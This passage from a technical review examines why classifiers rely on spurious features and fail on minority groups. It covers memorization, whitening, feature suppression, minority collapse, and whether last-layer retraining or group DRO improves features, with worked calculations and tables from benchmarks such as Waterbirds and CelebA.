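The same calculation shows how the result depends on the data:

| Setting | a | b | Mean test margin, majority | Mean test margin, minority |
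|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Spurious scale of 1 instead of 5 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 5% minority instead of 10% | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.25 |
| Noise vectors of length 5 instead of 20 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 500 examples in each group | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 800 majority examples discarded | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a 5% minority, the classifier misclassifies the average new minority example. With shorter noise vectors, memorizing is 16 times as hard, and the classifier relies almost entirely on the core feature. When the groups are equal in size, the spurious feature is useless and b is zero.

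Giving the minority examples more weight in the loss would not change these numbers, because every example needs a margin of at least 1 whatever its weight. Discarding majority examples does change the solution, because it removes examples that a classifier that uses the core features would have to fit. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* makes this argument about large models in general. This argument may help explain why Kirichenko and colleagues got better results on CelebA by discarding examples than by sampling the rare groups more often.

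The orthogonality assumption holds well only when there are far more noise coordinates than examples. Holstege and colleagues use 2,000 coordinates for 1,000 examples in their illustration, so fitting one example's noise disturbs the others. This makes memorizing harder than the calculation assumes, and the minority's mean margin should be somewhat above 0.07. The noise also randomly shifts the scores of new examples, typically by about 0.2, so many minority examples would still be misclassified.

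### Memorized minority examples

In the worked example, the core feature has a small scale but very little noise. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reaches a similar result for a noisy core feature. Suppose the core feature is the label plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. It then has the wrong sign for 16% of all examples, and a classifier that relies on it must memorize at least those. If the spurious feature has almost no noise and the minority makes up 5% of the data, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature must memorize only that 5%.

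The paper proves that the squared length of the weights grows with the size of the minority when the classifier relies on the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole dataset when it relies on the core feature. When the minority is small enough and there are enough noise coordinates, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. The proof requires the minority to be at most about one example in 2,000, a much smaller share than in the benchmarks.

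Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested the role of noise by training a linear model on similar data with and without it. Both versions of the data had a 10% minority and a spurious feature with five times the scale of the core feature. In both, the model first relied on the spurious feature. Without noise, it could fit the minority examples only by shifting its weight to the core feature, and it then classified new minority examples well. With noise, it memorized the minority examples instead, which left almost no training error to push it toward the core feature.

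Bayat and colleagues looked for memorization in a real network by estimating a *self-influence* score for each Waterbirds training image. The score is the probability the network gives to the image's correct label when the image is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. Minority images had higher scores than majority images after standard training, so the network's predictions for them depended more on having trained on those images.

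*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of a network that most affect accuracy in each group. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and examined its channels, the sets of weights that each compute one feature map. For each group, they set to zero the one to three channels with the largest weights or loss gradients. This changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups but by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. The largest change corresponds to 22 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water.

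When You et al. altered the same channels, test accuracy stayed relatively stable. This fits memorization better than another explanation, that any disturbance to the network might change more minority predictions because minority examples probably lie closer to the decision boundary. The important channels were spread over several layers, with many early in the network, so memorization isn't confined to the last layer.

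In the same experiment, the network's accuracy was as follows:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is about 12 points in both minority groups and under 2 points in the majority groups. Memorization can explain the larger gap, but not why this network also misclassified many of the minority images it had trained on, including half of the landbirds on water.

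Both research groups also designed training methods to reduce memorization, and both methods raised worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues' method raised it from 72.6% to 88.1%. But the methods also emphasize examples that are hard for the network, which tend to be minority examples, so the gains don't show how much of the original failure came from memorization.

### Does a larger model make this worse?

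A model with more parameters has more ways to memorize its training data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports image experiments that gave minority examples extra weight in the loss. The smallest CelebA network reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy, while the networks large enough to fit all the training data scored below 40%. Discarding majority examples instead left only 3.4% of the training data, but a large network trained on that subset reached 84.9%. Without either correction, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size.

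In simulations from the same paper, larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature. With equal groups, the largest models did best. Replacing the spurious feature with noise also stopped larger size from hurting minority accuracy. Size matters because it makes memorizing easier, as longer noise vectors do in the worked example.

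*How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?* proves a more favourable result for random feature models, which resemble two-layer networks but train only the last layer. As the number of features grows, error on the minority group either falls or stays the same. The two groups in this model have the same distribution of inputs but different relationships between input and outcome. No feature such as a background distinguishes them, so the analysis excludes the shortcut that causes the errors in the other paper. An earlier version of the analysis used a plain linear model, in which extra parameters did worsen predictions for the minority when the signal was strong relative to the noise. Theory therefore doesn't support a general rule that larger models help or harm minority groups.

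### Why spurious features are learned first

The scale of a feature also affects how fast a model learns it. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times the feature. In the worked example, this average is 1 for the core coordinate and 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the spurious one. After one step, the spurious weight is four times as large as the core weight and multiplies a feature that is five times as large, so the spurious feature contributes 20 times as much to the score.

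*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* extends this to a simplified model of neural network training. If p is the majority's share of the data and βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, the network learns the spurious feature faster when

βₛ(2p − 1) > β꜀.

With a 10% minority, the expected loss on minority examples early in training is higher than the loss from guessing once the spurious feature is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core one. The paper found a matching pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, where the scores for backgrounds alone settled much sooner than those for birds alone.

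Learning the spurious feature first also slows learning of the core feature, and *Complexity Matters* calculates by how much. Suppose part of the network has learned the spurious feature and assigns probability p to the label it indicates, where p is the fraction of majority examples. This is the best possible prediction from that feature alone. The remaining error is 1 − p on majority examples and p on minority examples, which averages 2p(1 − p). A network that had learned nothing would have an error of 1/2 on every example. The training signal for the core feature is therefore 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the correlation.

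This factor is 36% when p = 0.9, 19% when p = 0.95 and 4% when p = 0.99. It reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect. That agrees with the Dominoes experiments, where models failed to learn the harder half only when the correlation was 100%.

The slower learning can leave a network with core features that its output layer underuses, even without memorization. Suppose the core feature contributes C to the score of every example, and the spurious feature adds S for the majority and subtracts S for the minority. The average loss is

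p log(1 + e^(−C−S)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^(−C+S)).

For p = 0.9, the value of S that minimizes this loss is 2.2 when C = 0, 1.6 when C = 1 and 1.2 when C = 3. At C = 1, the network has partly learned the core feature, but a minority example still scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and is misclassified. C must exceed about 1.4 before minority examples are classified correctly. On data with equal groups, the best S is zero for any C, so refitting the last layer can correct the predictions without improving the core feature. In the experiments in *Complexity Matters*, last-layer retraining worked this way, greatly reducing the weights on neurons that had learned the spurious feature relative to those on core neurons.

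*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, as long as the spurious correlation holds, there is a trade-off between lowering test loss and relying less on the spurious feature. This is consistent with the drop in mean accuracy after DFR.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed learning in a two-layer network from start to finish. Every input coordinate is +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, so neither predicts it alone. A third, spurious coordinate usually matches the label. The network trains on new examples at every step, so it cannot reduce its loss by memorizing old ones.

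The weights on the spurious coordinate provably grow exponentially and soon determine the predictions. Majority examples then have large margins, so they have little influence on the weights, which suppresses learning of the first two coordinates. If the minority's share shrinks quickly enough as the number of coordinates grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the task without the spurious coordinate.

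A network can therefore fail a minority group without memorization, although memorization does remove the pressure that would otherwise correct the failure. The theorem describes a network that has not learned the core feature, so a new last layer could not fix it. However, in simulations with 100 coordinates where the minority's share stayed constant and was large enough, some neurons eventually learned the core feature while others kept the spurious one, and the network classified both groups correctly.

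These results also depend on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same step size to every weight, while Adam, a popular alternative, adapts it for each weight. On synthetic data with a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam gave higher test accuracy than SGD. The core feature was also easier to decode from the networks trained with Adam, and the spurious feature was harder to decode. A theory of SGD may therefore overstate the problem for networks trained with Adam.

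### What whitening changes

If the output layer relies on spurious features because their high variance lets it use small weights, equalizing the variances should reduce that reliance. Whitening does this by replacing the features with the zₖ, so that the penalty on the weights becomes Σ vₖ², which favors no direction. It requires no group labels and no knowledge of the spurious feature.

Holstege and colleagues proved a limiting result for the maximum-margin classifier after whitening on their synthetic data, when there are more noise coordinates than examples and both numbers are large. With the values from the worked example, the contributions to the score approach 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one, so the minority's mean test margin is 0.95 instead of about 0.07.

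These limits equal the coefficients from an ordinary linear regression of the label on the two features. After whitening, a feature's contribution therefore depends on how well it predicts the label, whatever its scale. In this example the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the correct value. If that standard deviation were 1 for both features, the same formula would give contributions of 0.40 for the core feature and 0.24 for the spurious one, and the minority's mean margin would be only 0.17. When the core feature predicts the label poorly, the spurious feature helps to predict it, and whitening can't remove that advantage.

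To test whitening on real data, Holstege and colleagues fitted linear probes to training representations from a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and from BERT for MultiNLI. They balanced the classes in the image datasets but not the groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with whitening was 13.5 points higher than with no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than with *standardization*, which gives every feature the same variance but leaves the correlations between features. Whitening also significantly improved it on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

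Before whitening, the probes relied heavily on the directions with the most variance, as the maximum-margin account predicts. After whitening, they relied on directions with much less variance. This also happened on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy there hardly changed. Whitening helps only when the high-variance directions are the spurious ones, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple, high-variance feature. They also suggest that a classifier may need these words to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

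Whitening also adds less to methods that already correct the weights. Combined with DFR or AFR, it improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Adding whitening to NeuronTune, a method that removes features associated with errors before fitting the probe, lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. Results with newer networks were similar to those with ResNet-50 and BERT, except that standardization worked about as well as whitening on CelebA.

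Whitening can also amplify noise. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and dividing by that variance makes them very large. On the synthetic data, whitening with the raw variance estimates did badly when the two numbers were equal. Holstege and colleagues corrected the estimates with a standard statistical method. This avoided the problem on the synthetic data but made no significant difference on the three benchmarks.

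## When is the information missing or impossible to separate?

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes. Hill and colleagues note that it works only if the network learned both the core and the spurious features during standard training. But training can weaken a core feature, or mix it with a spurious one so thoroughly that no weighted sum separates them. The network may also never have learned features that only the subgroup needs, because they don't help classify the rest of the data.

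### How much accuracy the features lose

To measure how much damage is in the features, Tsoy and Konstantinov (*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, 2025) trained pairs of networks that differed only in their data. In the *clean* version of each dataset, the spurious attribute did not predict the label. In the *skewed* version, they replaced 127 of every 128 images with images that matched the spurious correlation. While the skewed network trained, they also trained an extra final layer on its features, using clean data. If that layer still made more errors than the clean network, the difference must come from the features.

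The table shows average error on clean test images for a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights. The last two columns show the difference between the two error rates multiplied by the shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| Dataset | Error, clean training | Error, skewed training | Extra error that a clean last layer removes | Extra error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a digit as watermark | 4.3% | 25.3% | 16.0 points | 5.0 points |
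| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 10.8 points | 5.3 points |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 10.8 points | 2.7 points |

Across these datasets and four architectures, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the extra error, and the features accounted for the rest. On Waterbirds, most of the ResNet-18's feature damage arose in the final block of layers before the output.

How much of the failure seems to come from the features rather than the last layer depends on which one is replaced. When Tsoy and Konstantinov kept the clean network's features and trained a last layer on skewed data, the ResNet-18's error on Waterbirds barely rose. The skewed data did little harm to the last layer when the background was hard to extract from the features. Successfully retraining the last layer therefore doesn't rule out that the feature extractor contributed to the original failure.

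### Training can suppress a useful feature

A probe can decode some information even from an untrained network, whose weights are random. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used this as a baseline. In one of their datasets, each image shows a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, identified either letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training can therefore *enhance* a feature, making it easier to decode than before, or *suppress* it, making it harder.

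Another dataset contained objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. When the network had to classify objects by one of these features, training enhanced that feature and partly suppressed the other two, though probes could still decode both better than chance. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour stayed almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but training made shape harder to decode from two of its layers. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the network favoured shape. In both pairings, it favoured the feature that was easier to decode before training.

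These results, like the failure on cars and trucks, involve perfect correlations. But Hermann and Lampinen also found suppression when neither feature matched the label perfectly. They trained a five-layer network on 256 strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string held an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half held a hard one, which requires XOR (checking whether inputs differ). The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, but the network relied more on the easy one even when it matched in only 80%.

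Probes on the last hidden layer could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. But a probe could recover a single input digit with about 80% accuracy even when the feature it belonged to was useless for the task, so the network had kept much of the information about individual digits but not the feature they formed together.

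This failure is more serious than those on Dominoes at 95% and 99% correlation, where probes could still decode the core half. This may be because the Dominoes networks had far more training examples and their core feature always determined the label, whereas the hard feature here did not match the label in 10% of examples.

Longer training can sometimes recover a suppressed feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar, who also study an XOR feature with a simpler spurious one, estimate how long this takes for one idealized neuron. Let λ be the minority's share of the data. Once the neuron has learned the spurious feature, its remaining average error of 2λ(1 − λ) drives the learning of the core feature, whose weight grows exponentially at the rate

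R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*, where γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ).

If the core weight starts at a small value w₀, it overtakes the spurious weight after a time of about log(√γ*/w₀)/R, where time is the number of training steps times the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.001, this time is about 18 for a 10% minority, 84 for 1% and 570 for 0.1%. A probe could therefore fail because training stopped too early. However, the calculation assumes new examples at every step, so it leaves out memorization, which could remove this error first.

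### When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut

On Waterbirds, the core feature is more reliable than the spurious one, the background, which disagrees with the label in 5% of training images. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang study the reverse case, where the spurious feature is more reliable. This can happen when experts often mislabel a disease but a hospital's marker on the scan almost always matches the recorded label.

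They analyze a linear network trained on two signals. Let η_c² be the variance of the noise between the core signal and the label, and η_s² the variance of the noise in the spurious signal. The weights that minimize the training loss give the core signal a share of

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

and the spurious signal the remaining 1 − α. A noisier core signal therefore gets less weight.

If the network has only one feature, both signals must share it. A new last layer can rescale this feature but can't change the mixture. With a core signal variance of 1 and noise levels of η_c² = 0.04 and η_s² = 0.25, α is 0.86. After the best rescaling on data without the spurious correlation, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is 0.6% of the core signal's variance. Swapping the noise levels lowers α to 0.14 and raises this extra error to 61%. The layer must then scale the feature up to recover the core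 signal, which also scales up the spurious part, and that part is pure noise in this data.

For networks with several features, the paper proves that if the core signal is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the best possible error, where η_c and η_s are the noise levels of the core and spurious signals. If the core signal is noisier, the error can exceed the best possible error by a factor that grows with the same ratio.

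To test this, Ye and colleagues flipped some of the labels and compared two probes, one on the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet and one on the features of the same network after standard training. On Dominoes, standard training raised the probe's accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core half was less noisy than the digit, but lowered it by up to 12 points when the core half was noisier. On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without added noise but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong. Training was already harmful at 6% label noise, just above the background's 5% noise.

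The results on CelebA fit the theory less well. Training still improved the probe by 0.5 points at 10% noise, even though the spurious attribute was wrong in only about 6% of examples. Comparing the noise levels predicts the direction of the change but not the exact point at which training becomes harmful.

The proposed remedy keeps some of the pretrained features. It compresses the ImageNet features into their main directions of variation, freezes these as a quarter of the final representation, and trains the rest in the standard way. On Waterbirds with 10% noise, this method reached 92.4% worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer, compared with 87.6% for standard training. The compressed ImageNet features alone reached 93.1%, so at that noise level the method helped by preserving what the network had before training, and the newly trained features added nothing. Without noise,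 standard training did best, at 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the ImageNet features.

### Very rare classes can merge

Extreme imbalance between classes can leave a network unable to tell the rare ones apart. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) call this *minority collapse* in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They predicted it with a model that assumes the earlier layers can produce any representation for each training example. The model limits only the average squared length of the representations and of the last layer's weight vectors, one for each class.

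When all classes are equally common, the best solution spreads the classes' weight vectors as far apart as possible. When some classes are much rarer, the common classes dominate the loss, so the solution uses the vectors' limited lengths mainly to keep the common classes apart. The angles between the rare classes' weight vectors shrink as the imbalance grows, and in numerical solutions they reach zero at a finite ratio of class sizes. The network then gives all the rare classes equal probability on any given input.

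Fang and colleagues then found the same collapse in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. When they increased the common CIFAR-10 classes from five images each to 5,000 and kept the rare classes at five, accuracy on the rare classes fell. Repeating the rare examples during training separated the rare classes' weight vectors again.

The fault described so far is in the last layer, and new weights might correct it. But *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) shows that the representations can merge too. In a closely related model, once the imbalance passes a sharp threshold, the rare classes' training examples all end up at a single point, so no readout could tell them apart.

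Minority collapse can't explain the failures on Waterbirds or CelebA, because it merges rare classes with each other and a task with two classes has no second rare class. It also requires extreme imbalance. With seven common classes, the rare classes' weight vectors in a ResNet-18 merged at a ratio of 5,000 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 to 1 on Fashion-MNIST, which leaves one or two images in each rare class. In CelebA, the ratio of non-blond to blond people is about 6 to 1. Minority collapse is a greater risk in tasks with many classes, such as identifying species, where some classes have only a handful of examples.

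### Skin lesions and mixed neurons

Features can also hold the core information in a form that is hard to separate from the spurious information. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for this in a model trained to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets, then applied DFR to a ResNet-50.

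| Group | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy after standard training, and report that DFR raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%. But a different group then had the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%. Missed cancers fell from about 171 to 68 among the 479 malignant test lesions without a patch, but false alarms rose from about 95 to 369 among the 1,658 benign lesions without a patch.

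Much of the change for lesions without a patch looks like a shift of the cutoff, because the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% before retraining to 81.8% after. One would expect balancing the classes to shift the cutoff, since the training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one. For lesions with a patch, the same average rose from 82.5% to 97.2%, but that gain may be partly artificial. All the malignant images with patches were edited and the benign ones were not, so the new layer might have learned to recognize the editing.

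These accuracies don't show why DFR did no better on lesions without a patch. The features may have been poor, the lesions may be hard to classify from photographs, or the balanced set of 240 images may have been too small.

Le and colleagues examined the features themselves using *activation maps*, which show where in an image a neuron responds most strongly. They found three kinds of neuron. The first kind responded mainly to patches or to irrelevant areas such as the image's edge, and DFR had set their weights to zero. The second responded to the lesion whether or not a patch was present. The third responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these mixed neurons. Maps of the whole prediction showed that the patch still influenced it somewhat in certain images.

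The mixed neurons show that retraining did not remove every response to the patch, but the last layer may still weight these neurons so that the patch's effect cancels out. An activation map shows where a neuron responds, but not what it detects there or how much its response changes the prediction. Le and colleagues present only selected examples, and they acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. A more direct test would add or remove a patch while leaving the lesion unchanged, then measure the change in the class score.

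### Averaging can mix signals that were separate

Chew and Wang ran this kind of test on Dominoes images by swapping each half in turn. If E_core is the total absolute change in the network's output when the core half changes, and E_spu is the change when the spurious half does, their measure, the *core effect percentage*, is the average over images of

100 × E_core / (E_core + E_spu).

The output depends only on the core half at 100% and only on the spurious half at 0%. In the standard network, the two signals stayed mostly in different places until the network averaged each feature map into one number.

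Averaging a feature map over its positions can lose the information needed to separate two signals. Suppose a map has two positions, one over the photograph and one over the digit. Values of 1 and 3 average to 2, and so do values of 3 and 1, so a last layer that receives only the average can't tell whether the photograph produced the 1 or the 3. A real network has hundreds of maps, though, and a combination of their averages may still separate the signals.

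In Chew and Wang's replacement for the plain average, a small *attention module* computes the weight of each position from the contents of the map, so the weights can follow the core object if it moves. They trained only this module and the last layer, on balanced data. On Dominoes, the core effect percentage of the predictions was:

| Method | Core effect percentage |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
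| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra layer after averaging | 83.0% |
| DFR that also retrains the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Attention module | 95.2% |
| Standard training without the correlation | 95.6% |

The extra layer after averaging made little difference. It might have extracted the core information if the averaged features had encoded it nonlinearly, although the balanced set may have been too small to train the layer well. Retraining the last convolutional layer adjusts more parameters than training the attention module but helped less, so the module's advantage doesn't come only from having more parameters.

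The improvement in accuracy was smaller than the change in the core effect. These are the accuracies on minority groups for ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights:

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Attention module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious (generated photographs) | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
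| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

The module gained 1.2 to 4.0 points over DFR. On Dominoes, its predictions depended on the photograph almost as much as those of a network trained without the correlation, but it still misclassified 21% of the minority examples. The core effect percentage measures which half of the image influences the output, not whether the features of that half are good enough to classify it correctly.

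The module also needs the two signals to be in different places. On coloured digits, where every stroke carries both shape and colour, it did about as well as DFR. The module recovers information that the network loses through averaging, but it can't recover core features that the earlier layers never computed.

### Subgroups that need different features

In most of the examples so far, the minority group shares its core feature with the majority. A waterbird has the same bill and feet on land as on water, so a network can learn these features from the more common images of waterbirds on water. In other subgroups, different features may indicate the same label.

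*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to decide whether a digit is even or odd. A network that can do this for red digits doesn't need to learn anything new to do it for green ones. But learning that 2 and 4 are even doesn't help it recognize 6 or 8, so classifying digits under 5 and digits over 5 requires different information.

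The researchers trained a small network on a mixture of all the groups, then retrained its last layer on datasets of equal size with different proportions of each group. Accuracy on red and green digits stayed roughly the same as the proportions changed, but accuracy on the higher or lower digits fell sharply as their share of the retraining data approached zero. The groups had equal shares of even and odd digits, equal shares of the original data and equal initial accuracy, so none of these could explain the difference.

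In this version of the experiment, the network had already trained on every digit and only the last layer changed, so the fall in accuracy came from how that layer weighted the features, not from missing features. The result does show that balanced held-out data must include the subgroup itself when its cues are different. When the researchers trained whole networks, the effect of a group's share on its loss was up to ten times as strong. Part of that larger effect could come from features that the networks didn't learn.

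They propose that the effect depends on how far apart the subgroups lie in the representation, which they measure with the *total variation distance*. For two groups, this is the largest difference, across all regions of the representation space, between their probabilities of falling in a region. It is computed separately for each class, and ranges from 0 when the groups are indistinguishable to 1 when they don't overlap. The distance between the higher and lower digits was 0.17. Between red and green digits it was about half that, close to the distance for a random split.

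Alloula and colleagues prove a limit on how much subgroup accuracy can differ between two last layers that use the same features but were fitted to different proportions of the subgroups. If the distance is at most ε, each subgroup's accuracy can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in the layers' overall accuracy. When overall accuracy is equal, an ε of 0.02 gives a limit of 4 percentage points. An ε of 0.17 gives a limit of 34 points, which is too loose to predict much about the actual difference. Small samples also tend to make the estimated distance too large.

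On chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, the distance was correlated with how much a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data affected accuracy. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. In two larger radiology models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or view improved subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

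A large distance between the representations of two subgroups doesn't prove that they need different core features. On Waterbirds, the representations of waterbirds on land and on water could lie far apart just because the network encodes the background. To distinguish these cases, one could fit a probe on all the groups but one, with the background balanced, and test it on the group left out. If that probe fails but one fitted on examples of the left-out group succeeds, the representation contains the features needed to classify that group, but they differ from the ones that work for the other groups. If both probes fail despite plenty of examples, the representation probably lacks something that the group needs.

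### Conditions for the claim to hold

Together, these failures suggest when a network with poor subgroup accuracy is likely to have features that a new last layer can use:

- **The training data contains enough exceptions to the correlation.** On Dominoes, 1% was enough. The necessary share is probably higher when the core feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one.
- **The core feature predicts the recorded labels at least as reliably as the spurious one.** Checking a sample of the labels in each group can reveal whether this holds. If it doesn't, a probe on the pretrained features should serve as a baseline, because training may have made them worse.
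- **The network has enough data, or suitable pretraining, to learn the core feature at all.** Waterbirds is too small for a network that starts from random weights.
- **The representation keeps the core and spurious signals separable.** If a probe on the final features does poorly, it is worth trying one that can weight positions in the feature maps before concluding that the information is missing.
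- **The subgroup shares its core features with common groups, or has enough examples of its own.** A subgroup with different cues needs them both while the network learns its features and when the new last layer is fitted.

The conditions can partly compensate for one another. For example, pretraining on bird photographs can give a network features that it could not learn from a small, biased dataset. The conditions also apply to each subgroup separately, so one network can have usable features for one rare group and lack them for another.

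## Do robust training methods improve the features or only their weighting?

Standard training ignores groups. Several methods that protect rare groups train the whole network differently and greatly raise worst-group accuracy. The gain could come from better features or from a last layer that weights much the same features better. Researchers can tell which by replacing the last layer of each network and comparing the results.

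### How robust training changes the loss

The simplest robust method is *reweighting*, which draws training examples from every group equally often. Training then minimizes (1/k) Σ L_g(θ), where k is the number of groups and L_g is the average loss in group g. Developers who don't have group labels can balance the classes instead.

Izmailov and colleagues give the objective of group DRO, which targets the worst group, as

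min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g],

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. During training, the algorithm keeps shifting weight toward the groups with the highest loss. The second term compensates for overfitting, which makes the training loss of a small group look better than its loss on new data. With C = 3, it adds 0.40 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.05 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

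Both methods affect every layer, so they could change the features. But a network that fits all its training examples has almost no loss left in any group, so weighting the loss then has little effect. Both methods therefore often depend on stopping training early.

### Replacing the last layer of every network

Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with each method and then used DFR to fit new last layers on balanced held-out data. If robust training had produced better features, its networks should still have had higher worst-group accuracy than the standard ones after this refitting. The table shows worst-group accuracy for standard training and for group DRO with early stopping.

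| Dataset | Standard, own last layer | Group DRO, own last layer | Standard, new last layer | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |

On CelebA, group DRO's lead over standard training shrank from 46.6 points to 1.7, and 1.7 points is about three of the 180 blond men in the test set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, standard training did slightly better. None of the robust methods that Izmailov and colleagues tried kept an advantage of more than 1 to 2 points over standard training on any dataset. They tuned group DRO for worst-group accuracy but didn't do the same for standard training, so the comparison if anything favoured group DRO.

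Training a new last layer did not improve the best group DRO networks either, except on satellite images. The held-out satellite images came from the same later years as the test images, so the new layer could also adapt to changes over time. Group DRO had apparently already found nearly the best weights for its features. Izmailov and colleagues note that DFR may not find the best possible linear classifier, so it could have missed small differences between features.

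Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested the same question by balancing the data in only one stage of training at a time. They averaged the change in worst-group accuracy over datasets with the same main problem:

| Main problem in the training data | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute is correlated with the label | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
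| Some classes are rare | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Some attributes are rare | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Some attributes are absent | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

For spurious correlations, this agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' result. For rare attributes, such as a rarely photographed setting, only balancing the data used to learn the features helped, and the gain was small. Yang and colleagues conclude that features from standard training are good enough for some problems but not all. When group labels weren't available, they balanced classes instead of groups, so their results may understate how much group-balanced data could improve the features.

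In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which used training sets of about 800 examples, group DRO generally corrected the networks more than DFR did. The study suggests two likely reasons: group DRO could update every layer, and it used the whole training set, whereas DFR used a small subset with the same number of minority examples. The experiment doesn't separate these reasons. If the extra majority examples explain the advantage, group DRO's features may have been no better.

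### Early stopping, weight decay and augmentation

Developers also use more general techniques against spurious correlations. Izmailov and colleagues found that these, too, mostly changed the weighting.

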